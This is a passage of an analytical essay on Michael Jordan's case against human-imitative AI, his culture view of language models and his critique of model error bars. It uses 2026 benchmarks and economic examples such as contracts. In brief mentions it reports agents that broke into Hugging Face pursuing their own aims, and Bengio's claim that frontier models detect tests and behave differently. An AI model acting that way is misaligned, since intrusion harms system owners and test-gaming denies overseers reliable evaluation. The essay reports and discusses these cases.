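Jordan argues that human-imitative AI should not be the field's main aim. He thinks people most need intelligence augmentation (IA) and intelligent infrastructure (II), and that success at imitating human intelligence is neither sufficient nor necessary to provide them. In his view, IA and II require an engineering discipline for systems that combine data, computers and people. That discipline does not exist yet, so he thinks researchers should work on creating it. He adds that the field is in any case "very far from" achieving human-imitative AI.

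His view of what people need depends partly on that claim about timing. If human-level machines are many decades away, better medical and transport systems should come first. But if such machines could arrive within a few years, they might change people's lives more than any improvement to hospitals would, and people should prepare for them even if they shouldn't be built.

Jordan uses self-driving cars to show why imitating humans is not enough. If every car drove as well as a careful person, cities would still have traffic jams. He expects a good transport system to look more like air traffic control, which coordinates many aircraft, than like today's mass of separate drivers. In the debate with Hanson, he said he did not like the word "autonomy" and that a sky full of planes making their own decisions would probably end in chaos. He also thought engineers could build a very good system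 for cars almost at once if they could remove the human drivers.

Robot taxis count against this to some extent. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has carried paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix since 2020 and has expanded to other American cities. Its cars share the road with human drivers, and no central system coordinates the traffic. Replacing the driver was enough to provide a useful service, although it did not reduce congestion. But Waymo relied on more than imitating human drivers. Its cars use laser sensors and very detailed maps, and staff can advise them remotely.

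The harder objection to answer is that people designed air traffic control, so a machine that matched people at all intellectual work could design a transport system as well as drive in one. A defender of Jordan can reply that the world already has eight billion people, and they have not produced a medical system that would have caught the outdated ultrasound figure. Such a system needs shared data, common standards, money, and someone with the authority to make rival hospitals cooperate. Millions of cheap machines with human-level intelligence would help with the design, and probably with some of the persuasion, but nobody knows how far they would overcome the hospitals' reasons for keeping their records to themselves.

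To argue that human-imitative AI is not necessary, Jordan asks whether chemical engineers should have begun by creating an artificial chemist to work out how to build a chemical factory. In 2021 he applied the comparison to DeepMind. He had read that its chief executive proposed to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve the other problems, and he told Hanson that this was "so wrong on so many levels".

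The history of chemical engineering shows that the field didn't need an artificial chemist, but not that one would have been useless, because the engineers of 1900 had no way to make one. Jordan needs the stronger claim that direct work on intelligence augmentation and intelligent infrastructure achieves more than work on human-like machines for the same money and talent. He supports that claim with analogies rather than measurements.

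One could reply to Jordan that much of the engineering discipline he calls missing already exists. Statisticians have long studied how models perform on data unlike those they were trained on, and control engineers know a great deal about feedback. Hanson reminded Jordan that Donald Norman, one of his doctoral supervisors, was an early champion of designing devices to fit their users. Jordan can fairly answer that these are ingredients that still have to be combined. Chemistry and the study of fluids existed before anyone combined them into chemical engineering, and the specialists in the ultrasound story did not form a working system.

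Jordan's own account of how engineering develops raises a further difficulty. He told Hanson that people built chemical factories before they had worked out the science, and that they learned by doing and sometimes failed. By that standard, today's AI companies could be at an early, accident-prone stage of a normal process. The comparison with chemical engineering would then be a good reason for those companies to adopt stricter practices, but not to change their goal.

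Hanson was disturbed that nobody could explain why such large neural networks worked, and Jordan said that this bothered him less. Even a very simple method that answers each new question by looking up the most similar past cases would, with enough data, pick up patterns that nobody understood. Jordan cared less about a theory of what happens inside a neural network than about what happens when such systems enter a society in which people have their own interests and adapt their behaviour to the systems.

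### The comments and the rejoinder

Most of the eleven comments in the *Harvard Data Science Review* were friendly. In his rejoinder, Jordan wrote that many of the commentators seemed to agree strongly with his decision to set human-imitative AI aside and discuss other things. He named two who did not, Brendan McCord and Andrew Lo. The other commentators included the statisticians Candès, Duchi and Sabatti (2019), in *Comments on Michael Jordan's Essay "The AI Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet"*, and Gregory Crane, a classicist who runs a digital library of Greek and Latin texts. Duchi had been one of Jordan's doctoral students.

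Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist known for her work on language and on cooperation between people and computers, agreed with Jordan's main demand. Grosz (2019), in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet"*, singled out his call for an engineering discipline and his insistence that systems should work as their makers claim. She thought the essay helped to show that people had lost sight of the richness of human intelligence and had failed to separate basic understanding from engineering. But she thought Jordan had left out an important lesson from history and a crucial dimension of the engineering challenge, and that the new discipline would have to address both.

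In *Comments on Michael Jordan's Essay "The AI Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet"*, the Stanford statistician David Donoho (2019) argued that the successes of the previous decade came from recording what people did when they faced a task and reusing the recordings to make new decisions. The result could match or slightly exceed human performance, because fatigue and impulse don't affect a recording. But "recycled human intelligence does not deserve to be called augmented intelligence", he wrote, because it doesn't extend the range of things people can do. He also thought it risky, since it could give systematically wrong answers. His example was the spellchecker, which for a careful speller is as likely to introduce a memorable mistake as to remove one.

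Donoho's test of IA is stricter than Jordan's. A chatbot that repeats what good doctors would say fails it, because the chatbot adds nothing to what humanity can do. But it adds a great deal to what a patient can do if there is no doctor within a day's travel. Jordan's definition covers that case, and it seems more useful for judging a service that people use.

Donoho's description fits a system that learns only from human examples, but it fits much less well when a system learns from its own practice. One of the earliest examples of such a system came up in Jordan's debate with Hanson. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, had trained a backgammon program on moves he had labelled himself, and Hanson asked him what would happen when a better player came along. Tesauro then let two networks play each other for about a month, and wrote to Hanson that the program was now beating him and he did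 not know how. Developers of language models now combine the two methods by starting with human writing and then having the model practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. After ChatGPT had made such systems famous, Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, still called "AI Singularity" the wrong narrative. He attributed the acceleration to a change in how researchers work, above all the sharing of data and code and open competition on the same tasks.

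McCord asked what researchers could use as a guide if not the brain, given how hard it is to imagine any other intelligence. Jordan answered with a story about Martians who study the Earth for ideas to improve their clunky computers. They notice brains first, but find them extremely hard to understand. Then they notice that almost every restaurant in any city has the ingredients for every dish on its menu, day after day. Many small businesses produce this result by making local decisions, each with only a small part of the information. The system adapts to the weather, works in villages and capitals alike, and has been running for thousands of years, so the Martians have good reason to call it intelligent.

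Jordan concluded from this that microeconomics should join computer science and statistics in the field, with markets as a tool for designing systems, though he denied that market forces were a panacea. The restaurants show that a group can manage something that none of its members could plan. They are a weaker answer to McCord, because human brains make all the local decisions, and a Martian who copied the arrangement would still need something to replace the cooks and wholesalers.

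### The unsolved problems, eight years on

Jordan wrote in the essay that researchers still needed to bring meaning and reasoning into systems that process language, to infer and represent causes, to represent uncertainty in a way that computers can handle efficiently, and to build systems that formulate and pursue long-term goals. He also predicted that for the foreseeable future computers would not match people's ability to reason abstractly about real-world situations. The Institute (2021), an IEEE publication, reprinted that forecast in September 2021, fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

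By then Jordan had already misjudged one case. Hanson described a remarkably good translation system that researchers at Google had built without consulting a linguist or giving the program any grammar. Jordan said he thought it would not be very successful in the real world, and Hanson answered that people were already using it successfully. Later in the conversation Jordan said that such systems only mimicked people, and that the open problem was to connect them to meaning in the world. Hanson also misjudged what was coming. He had written a rebuttal of the essay titled "AI: Nope, the revolution is here and this time it is the real thing", but he too expected the drive towards ever larger networks to "slide off the cliff".

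Some of the most striking evidence on reasoning comes from mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of mostly unpublished problems that professional mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. When Epoch launched the hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because Epoch revised the collection in June 2026 to deal with errors in 42% of the problems, but no plausible correction would account for a jump that large. It is also hard to call the correct answers "recycled" when the model is unlikely to have seen solutions to the problems.

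Mathematical problems come fully stated, unlike real situations. The ARC-AGI tests, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, come closer to what Jordan had in mind. In the third version, from March 2026, a model gets no instructions and must work out the rules and aim of a small game by playing it. People can solve all of the games, but the best model at the launch scored 0.5%. In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra twice, with different software managing what the model could see and remember. It scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI. Jordan could fairly point out that the 37-point gain came from engineering around the model, with no change to the model itself. Even so, the lower score is a serious problem for his forecast about "the foreseeable future".

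Jordan's point about causes is harder to assess. Suppose that in a hospital's records half the patients took a drug and half recovered, with a recovery rate of 80% among those who took it and 20% among the rest. The drug may work, or doctors may have given it mostly to patients who were going to recover anyway. If doctors now give it to everyone, 80% will recover in the first case and 50% in the second, but the records look the same in both. Neither people nor machines, however good at prediction, can tell which explanation is right without an experiment or some outside knowledge. The ARC-AGI-3 games do require a model to learn what its own actions cause, but a player can safely try a move many times, while a hospital can't experiment so freely on patients. This item on Jordan's list remains partly open, and so does uncertainty, since language models still lack dependable error bars.

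The clearest measurements of AI's progress on long-term goals come from METR, an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR estimated this at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In 2026 it estimated at least 16 hours, about two working days, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The tasks are mostly software work, and a 50% success rate would be unacceptable in an employee.

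Models have also learned to operate ordinary software. In OSWorld, a 2024 test, a model sees screenshots of a computer and uses the mouse and keyboard to do tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. People completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model at the time completed about 12%. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% on a corrected version of the test, and several generations of models have followed.

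These results show models pursuing goals for much longer than anyone could have claimed in 2018. They are weaker evidence that models can formulate goals, because the testers choose the tasks. Models sometimes adopt aims of their own, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did, but that is not really the ability Jordan was asking for.

Jordan's "very far from" was a fair description of the machines of April 2018. It gives no date, so strictly speaking no test result can refute it as a forecast. But Jordan used it as advice about where to put effort, which implies that the gap would last for some time. For abstract reasoning about problems that fit on a screen, it lasted well under a decade. The claim has held up better for physical work, where LeCun's comparison with the 17-year-old learner driver still applies, and for tasks in which a person has to decide what is worth doing.

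### The artificial chemist today

In 2023 Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to web search, technical manuals and laboratory robots. Given a request in plain English, the system planned two well-known types of chemical reaction and used the robots to carry them out. This was a long way from running a factory, but would Jordan's comparison still hold if a machine could design a complete chemical process?

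His statement about the past would still be true, since chemical engineering did arise without an artificial chemist. His advice would be harder to defend, depending on the sort of machine. If engineers had built a specialized program for chemical processes, Jordan could welcome it as a success for his own approach. He reacted that way to DeepMind's work on protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. He told Hanson that it was good science and a real contribution to human knowledge, but "that's not AI", because it combined optimization with biological knowledge in a well-engineered way. That is a reasonable description of the system, though it would be an evasion to apply it to every success, because then no machine could count as evidence that human-imitative AI is useful.

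GPT-4 is a harder case for Jordan's argument, because its developers did not set out to build a tool for chemists. They trained it on human writing about almost everything, and it gained some competence in chemistry in the process. That is fairly close to making the artificial chemist first. It may not be the best way to get a chemical factory, though, because a process design still needs measurements from a pilot plant, a study of what could explode, and people who are accountable for the result. A model can help with all of this, but its help is most valuable where engineers can already check its work using the discipline that Jordan admires.

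Software is where companies have come closest to doing what he ridiculed. They built an artificial programmer, and it now helps to build its own successors. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that by August Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision. The second figure is based on ratings made by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its target of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said that people still set the research priorities, and that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention.

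An outside test in July 2026 gave a more mixed result. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering without a human programmer, but the researchers who wrote the papers examined the agents' results and rejected them in both cases.

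## Language models as collections of human contributions

In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, Jordan (2025) compares a language model to a culture. OpenAI's phrase "automated research intern" instead encourages people to picture a single worker. Jordan grants that a language model seems like one human-like being because its language is so fluent. But developers build it from the writing of a vast number of people, so anyone who uses it is dealing indirectly with all of them. Where many of their contributions agree, training turns the agreement into useful abstractions, which strengthen the illusion of a person. Cultures also store stories, opinions and abstractions, and they have personalities, so Jordan thinks the comparison with a culture is as valid as the comparison with a person.

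Jordan chose the word "collectivist" partly to provoke. In the Thriving on Overload podcast interview *Michael I. Jordan on a collectivist perspective on AI* (2025), he said that people in Silicon Valley's libertarian tradition associate the word with socialism and communism, and that he wanted engineers to adopt it as a technical term from economics.

### From social intelligence to networks

Jordan begins by claiming that much of human intelligence is social. He said on the podcast that he would not do very well on a desert island, because he needs to ask people how to do things. The paper illustrates the point with a two-branched maze, where a mouse learns that there is twice as much food on the left as on the right. If the food is on only one side in each trial, and on the left two times in three, a mouse that always goes left eats 67% of the time. Real mice often go left on only two-thirds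 of their trials, and people do much the same in similar experiments. A mouse that does this eats 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9 of the time, or about 56%, so it seems to be making a mistake.

Suppose 300 mice enter a maze with 200 portions of food on the left and 100 on the right. If they all go left, 100 mice go hungry and 100 portions go to waste. If each mouse independently goes left with probability 2/3, about 200 go left and 100 go right. The split is rarely exact, but on average only six or seven mice go hungry. Jordan finds it appealing to think that mice evolved this habit because they live among other mice, but he doesn't claim to have proved it.

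He then argues that a machine with one person's abilities is the wrong thing to aim at, because a good outcome often depends on an arrangement between people. Someone who forages alone may or may not find fruit on a given day. Once a group has created a market, fruit is there every day, and somebody can open a pastry shop that relies on it. A cleverer forager would bring home more fruit, but nobody else could plan a business around it.

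Jordan concludes that engineers should design the whole network in which language models take part. His examples are the networks that already run commerce, healthcare and transport, where people and machines each share some of what they have and withhold the rest. He thinks such a system is more like a market than a chatbot or a personal secretary, which he calls mere roles in the market.

The mice example shows that sensible behaviour can depend on the group, but not that an individual could never work out the right behaviour, since the calculation takes a few lines of arithmetic. The conclusion about networks also has a gap, because a network could consist almost entirely of machines. The host of Machine Learning Street Talk raised this in May 2026, when he asked what Jordan would say to people in Silicon Valley who expect the economics to emerge without extra work once they build systems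 of many agents. Jordan answered that a chemical engineer who throws a lot of ingredients together gets explosions and plants that lose money. That is a good reason to design the network carefully, but it does not show that the machines in it should have modest abilities. Jordan wants people to keep a central place because he thinks technology should provide them with jobs and income. This is a judgement about what technology is for, and it does not follow from intelligence being social.

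### Neighbouring views

Jordan acknowledges earlier research on "collective intelligence" and divides it into two branches. In one, researchers run experiments on how groups of people perform. In the other, they build artificial groups and choose each member's goal, as an engineer might reward every robot in a warehouse for keeping the aisles clear. Jordan is interested in systems where many of the participants are people. The designer of a hospital network can't choose what patients want, so Jordan says designers must understand and respect people's goals.

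Jordan also thinks language models do more than copy, because training produces abstractions. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that a model repackages human cleverness and could become cleverer still. His view differs from that of Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who in 2021 called such models "stochastic parrots", meaning they stitch together pieces of text according to probability, without reference to meaning.

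Jordan set out part of this position before ChatGPT existed, in *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), which he wrote with the political theorist Danielle Allen, the economist Glen Weyl and others. The paper criticised the goals of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory. It objected to measuring machines against people, trying to make machines independent of people, and concentrating money and decisions in a small group of engineers. According to the paper, Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in a single year, through OpenAI, in developing GPT-3 with a staff of about 150. It estimated that the sum per employee was roughly the same as at Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, in 1975.

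They supported their view of intelligence as "social and relational" with the history of early humans, who improved their stone tools very slowly until they had ways to communicate and remember as groups. They also argued that a machine will usually gain by communicating with other machines and people, since no machine can solve most real problems exactly by itself. For example, storing one student's preferences over every possible combination of courses in a single semester would take more space than all the computers on Earth have. This argument shows that communication is valuable, but a machine can communicate a great deal and still decide for itself what to do.

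They argued on economic grounds that a machine harms workers most when it is about as good as they are. A much worse machine doesn't replace them and a much better one brings substantial gains, but a machine at human level takes the job while saving the employer little. They therefore thought aiming for human level was the least productive direction for research.

In March 2025 the journal *Science* published a paper more closely related to Jordan's, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). The sociologist James Evans, who had also worked on *How AI Fails Us*, was a coauthor. The paper places language models in the same family as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A baker, for example, can learn from a price that flour has become scarce without learning about the drought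 that caused it. The price is a lossy summary, meaning that it discards most of the detail and nobody can recover the original from it. The paper describes a language model as a lossy summary of a huge body of text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is therefore dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants.

Farrell and colleagues go further than Jordan, calling the picture of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". They also say more than he does about how developers alter the culture that models transmit. Tens of thousands of paid workers rate a model's answers and so shape what it produces. A chatbot's polite refusal to take sides on abortion probably reflects the developer's decisions more than the balance of opinion on the internet.

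*A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use* (2026) gives another reason the comparison with a culture is imperfect. A real community has factions that fight over a question, and members who must answer for their claims and live with the consequences. A model's output does not come from such a struggle. If a few economists kept arguing against a false majority view until they won, they had more influence than their numbers would suggest. A model trained on writing from the time of that dispute would contain both opinions, but it would have no dissenters trying to prove the majority wrong. Users should therefore not treat its answer as humanity's considered judgment.

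### Error bars

Jordan's second charge, which he repeated in May and November 2026, is that language models have no error bars. An error bar is a range around an estimate that shows how far off it may be, and statisticians call working out such ranges uncertainty quantification. Jordan told Machine Learning Street Talk that when a user asks a model how sure it is, the model imitates what people on the internet replied when asked the same thing. He said that the builders only train it to predict the next word, and that this involves no thinking about uncertainty.

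His explanation is partly wrong, because a model's core training does reward accurate probabilities. At each word the model receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. Suppose a phrase continues with "rain" in 70% of texts and with "snow" in 30%. If the model gives "rain" a probability q and "snow" the rest, its average penalty is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This is smallest at q = 0.7, where it is about 0.61. A model that gives "rain" a probability of 99% has an average penalty of about 1.39.

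The trouble seems to begin after core training. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence on exam questions closely matched its accuracy at that stage, but matched it less closely after the further training that turned it into a product. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that Xie and colleagues found the same pattern more generally. Training on examples tends to leave a model calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Training a model to maximise a reward tends to make it overconfident.

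Jordan's conclusion is stronger than his explanation of the cause. His paper cites a 2025 experiment in which Sun and colleagues gave five models reasoning problems with known answers and asked the models how likely each of their answers was to be right. All five overestimated this likelihood, by 20% to 60%. People who did the same problems were about as accurate as the better models but much less overconfident. When people could see a model's answer, their accuracy improved, but their overconfidence more than doubled.

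Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested commercially available models on a range of tasks and also found them overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on the easiest ones. Psychologists found the same "hard–easy effect" in people decades ago. Models that reason at length before answering gave more finely graded confidence estimates.

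The best models do better than these averages suggest. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, asked each model for its confidence, and graded the replies with the Brier score. This is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated confidence and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A model that gets 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions right scores 0.7 × 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.99², or about 0.29, if it always states 99% confidence, and 0.21 if it always states 70%. Someone who guesses blindly and always states 50% scores 0.25, which is better than the model scores when it states 99%, even though the model knows more.

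Several of the 15 models did worse than such a guesser despite reasonable accuracy. Two models scored better than the human tester. One tester is weak evidence about people in general, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that no model can sensibly estimate its own reliability. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

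A model can also be calibrated on average without its confidence being of much use. If it is right 70% of the time and always states 70%, its calibration is perfect, but nobody can tell which answers to check. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* therefore tested whether six frontier models stated higher confidence when they judged an author's age correctly than when they got it wrong. For five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to whether they were right or higher when they were wrong. The models differed consistently in their average confidence, so the number mainly showed which model had answered. The task is narrow and unusual, and the result may not hold for subjects on which models have had more training.

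A test on mathematics gave a more favourable result. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, then assign a probability to each. The researchers dropped 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the remaining 87. In about 71% of pairs of one resolved and one unresolved conjecture, the model had given the resolved one the higher probability, where chance would give 50%. The model could not have copied this ranking from replies on the internet, since nobody had solved the problems. But the measure covers only the order of the probabilities, so the result would have been the same if every probability had been 20 points too high.

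Part of the difficulty is that a model's internal numbers contain more information than its words. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the stated confidence of small models, with three to nine billion weights, is near maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right. The spread of the probabilities for possible next words separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated confidence does. Developers could in principle learn to pass this signal on to users.

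Good confidence estimates are useful in practice because they let a model decline to answer when it is unsure. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, argued that the usual tests discourage this, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a guess can only help. They proposed giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold stated in the question. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and a model that is 60% sure should abstain because it would lose 0.6 points on average by answering.

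OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much the choice of score matters. Its o4-mini model answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older model, o4-mini, scores higher on accuracy alone but makes almost three times as many errors.

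"No error bars" fairly described most chatbots in 2025, but it is too strong for the best models of 2026. Jordan can still object that a model's stated confidence is not a statistician's error bar, which comes with a guarantee under explicit assumptions. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that researchers can add an error bar from outside the model with conformal prediction, which uses past cases with known answers to widen a prediction until it would have contained the truth, say, 90% of the time. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the past ones, and Jordan thinks that assumption often fails.

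### Old data and unstudied cases

Suppose that 95% of the 1,000 patients in a hospital's records survived an operation. The usual margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way. With 100,000 patients from the same years and the same survival rate, it shrinks to about 0.14 points. If surgeons have since improved and survival is now 96%, the range from 1,000 patients still includes the current rate, but the range from 100,000 does not. Adding records from the same years makes the estimate more precise but also more misleading, because those records don't reflect the improvement.

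Jordan described such a case in the May interview: a patient learns that the survival figures are ten years old. The patient should widen the error bar, but classical statistics has no step for doing so. Jordan wants data to carry tags that record their provenance, and calculations to use those tags. Training a language model, by contrast, puts everything it learns into the same weights, with no reliable label for who wrote it or when. Chatbots that search the web can partly make up for this by reading a page's date and linking to it, but that does not help with what they learned in training.

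Jordan also said that people discount old data and allow for context almost seamlessly. His ultrasound story is a counterexample, because a trained geneticist missed that the machine had changed. People may be better at this than language models, but they are not reliable enough to be the standard.

A data set can also be unrepresentative because researchers have neglected a subject. Jordan's team examined this in AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding program, which has produced about 200 million predictions. They asked whether proteins with certain structural fluctuations were more likely to carry a chemical change called phosphorylation. Laboratories had measured too few structures to answer the question. The 200 million predictions gave an estimate with an extremely narrow error bar, but it was far from the true value. AlphaFold is accurate overall, but laboratories had probably measured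 few proteins of this sort. Jordan expects the same problem wherever scientists work on something new, and his team has a method for correcting it with a small number of fresh measurements.

### Knowledge that stays local

Jordan objects to the idea of one all-knowing machine because much of what people know never reaches a central data set. According to Schrepel, he sees little sense in a single model "sitting on a hill knowing everything", because people keep knowledge to themselves for privacy or competitive advantage. Other knowledge is too short-lived to collect. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that nobody could gather enough data to predict what a given passer-by would buy from Copenhagen's street markets in the next few seconds.

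The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument against central planning in the 1940s. Farrell and colleagues draw on him for their account of prices, which let people act on one another's knowledge without anyone having to collect it.

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party knows something relevant that the other does not. More data will not solve the problem if the informed party has a motive to hide what it knows. Thriving on Overload gives Jordan's example of an employer setting a wage. The worker knows how good she is and may pretend to be better, to get more pay, or to be worse, so that she can take it easy. Jordan thinks a superintelligence would face the same problem, because people would lie to it.

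The argument works well against a machine that is supposed to give everyone the right answer from a central store of data, but it is weaker against one that can gather information itself. A company can connect a model to its own records during a task, and the model can then use knowledge that the company would never publish. An agent can also ask questions, compare the replies and notice contradictions. The company's secrets may still stay inside the company, which fits Jordan's picture of many participants who each keep some knowledge private.

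The case for fearing superintelligence doesn't require it to be all-knowing, either. A general can win a war without knowing the enemy's plans if he guesses and adapts better than the other side. Jordan's argument implies a limit on how well any machine could run an economy from the centre, but no obvious limit on how far a machine could outdo people who are equally short of information.

### The objection from agents

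Critics of the culture comparison can accept Jordan's account of where a model comes from and still deny that we can infer from it what the model does. Jordan stresses that people, too, get most of their abilities from others, and he credits his own to forty years of education and "the culture of our civilization". If learning from a collective made something a culture rather than an agent, people would not be agents either.

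Besides training models on text, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described an experimental model, R1-Zero, that practised on problems with checkable answers and saw no worked solutions by people at this stage. Its score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%.

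Researchers dispute whether this added a new skill. Later that year Yue and colleagues found that the original models, given many attempts at each problem, solved at least as many problems as the versions trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that the practice mostly made the models reliable at what they could already do occasionally, and a defender of Jordan could say that the ability came from the human text. But a mathematician who finds a proof at the first attempt is far more useful than one who finds it once in a hundred attempts. And the text cannot have contained solutions to problems that nobody had solved, such as those that Khaitan and colleagues' model resolved.

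When a developer runs a model as an agent, a program gives it a goal, carries out the commands it writes, returns the results and repeats this, sometimes for hours. The people who wrote the training text don't help choose the next step. It is natural to think of the run as one agent with one task, even if a culture supplied nearly everything the model draws on.

Farrell and colleagues listed what intelligent agents can do: perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise them as evidence accumulates, and devise new goals. They saw no reason in principle why a machine could not do all this, but in March 2025 they judged every existing system to be very far from it. Since then, models have learned to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, as in the ARC-AGI-3 tests, so the gap has narrowed for all of these abilities except perhaps devising new goals. According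 to a summary by the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Bengio thinks that both main stages of training already give models implicit goals that nobody chose.

The host of Machine Learning Street Talk put to Jordan the objection that Hinton and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, regard the technology as an agent that can improve itself, not as a cultural technology. Jordan agreed that this was "very science fiction" and turned to the harm that such talk does to young people. He said he worried more about labour and capital than about a machine deciding to take over. Later he added that engineers work with self-improving algorithms all the time, and that he did not see them getting out of control "like a virus". He does not explain in the paper or this interview why a model that learns by trial and reward could not come to pursue aims of its own.

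Jordan could accept that some models are agents and reply that economists have long dealt with agents whose goals are hidden. The paper contains the beginnings of this reply, since he writes there of networks with non-human participants and of a model whose answers somebody may have slanted to suit their own aims. He also told the May interviewer that he does not need to know how another person's brain works, so long as the person is somewhat predictable.

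That reply works only if a machine's behaviour in tests is a good guide to its behaviour afterwards. Bengio doubts this, because frontier models can already detect when they are being tested and behave differently. He proposes replacing next-word prediction with a system that assigns probabilities to claims about the world. Jordan has asked for something similar for years, though he wants it so that doctors and scientists can trust its answers, whereas Bengio wants a machine with no goals of its own.

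## Markets, contracts and error correction: what he would build instead

Between 2022 and 2024, Jordan and his colleagues published work on several parts of the network of people and machines that he wants engineers to design: a contract that discourages companies from submitting worthless products, a model of the trade in personal data, and a method for correcting a machine's predictions.

### Three thinking styles

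Jordan sorts the ideas behind algorithms into three "thinking styles" and wants engineers to combine them. Computational thinking, the computer scientist's style, means splitting a problem into modules, hiding detail behind abstractions and making the result work at a large scale. A bank needs little more than this to calculate its clients' average balance, because the balances are already in its database.

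Inferential thinking comes from statistics. A hospital can't look up in its records whether a treatment will help a new patient. It has to treat the recorded patients as a sample from a larger population and say how far off its estimate may be.

Economic thinking deals with people who have a stake in the result. If a hospital's budget depends on its success rate, its doctors have a reason to be selective about which patients they record.

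Existing disciplines combine these styles in pairs. Machine learning joins computation with inference, econometrics joins inference with economics, and algorithmic game theory joins economics with computation. Jordan thinks each neglects the third style, so it solves only part of the problem when a system contains people, machines and data.

A larger sample reduces statistical error but not information asymmetry, such as when a worker hides how good she is. A railway that sells tickets has the same problem.

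Suppose a train carries 100 business travellers and 100 tourists. A flexible ticket is worth €100 to a business traveller and €45 to a tourist. A ticket that nobody can change or refund is worth €50 to a business traveller and €40 to a tourist. If the railway sells only flexible tickets, its best price is €100, which brings in €10,000 but is too high for the tourists. It would like to charge the two groups different prices, but if it asks passengers which group they belong to, the business travellers will say they are tourists. If the railway surveyed a million honest passengers, it would learn that half of them travel on business, but not whether a particular customer does.

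The railway does better if it offers both tickets, the flexible at €85 and the fixed at €40. Business travellers gain €15 from the flexible ticket and €10 from the fixed one, so they buy the flexible one. Tourists buy the fixed one. The railway takes €12,500, everyone travels, and the passengers reveal their group by what they choose. Economists call such a menu a contract. Mechanism design means choosing the rules so that self-interested people produce the outcome the designer wants. Jordan describes it as the inverse of game theory, which starts from the rules and predicts the outcome.

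A different kind of data can still help. A railway that sees weekday bookings on a company credit card can guess who is travelling on business. But passengers who notice this have a reason to pay with their own cards, and the railway then has to design a menu again.

### Contracts that pay for evidence

A drug regulator is in the railway's position. A company often knows better than the regulator whether its drug works, and it profits from an approval either way. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) starts with a company that can pay $10 million for a clinical trial, which a useless drug passes 5% of the time and an effective one 80% of the time.

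How well a 5% test keeps useless drugs off the market depends on how much approval is worth. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless expects to lose $5 million (0.05 × $100 million − $10 million), so it doesn't run a trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to gain $40 million (0.05 × $1 billion − $10 million), so it does. Suppose there are 2,000 useless drugs for every 100 effective ones, and all of them enter trials. The regulator approves 80 of the effective drugs and 100 of the useless ones, so about 56% of approved drugs don't work.

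Their solution uses e-values, which are calculated from the data, are never negative, and average at most 1 when the product is useless. A large e-value is evidence that the product works. A useless product has at most a 5% chance of an e-value of 20 or more, since otherwise the average would exceed 1.

The regulator then caps the company's profit from sales at the cost of the trial times the e-value. If C is the cost and E is the e-value, the company's expected net profit on a useless product is at most

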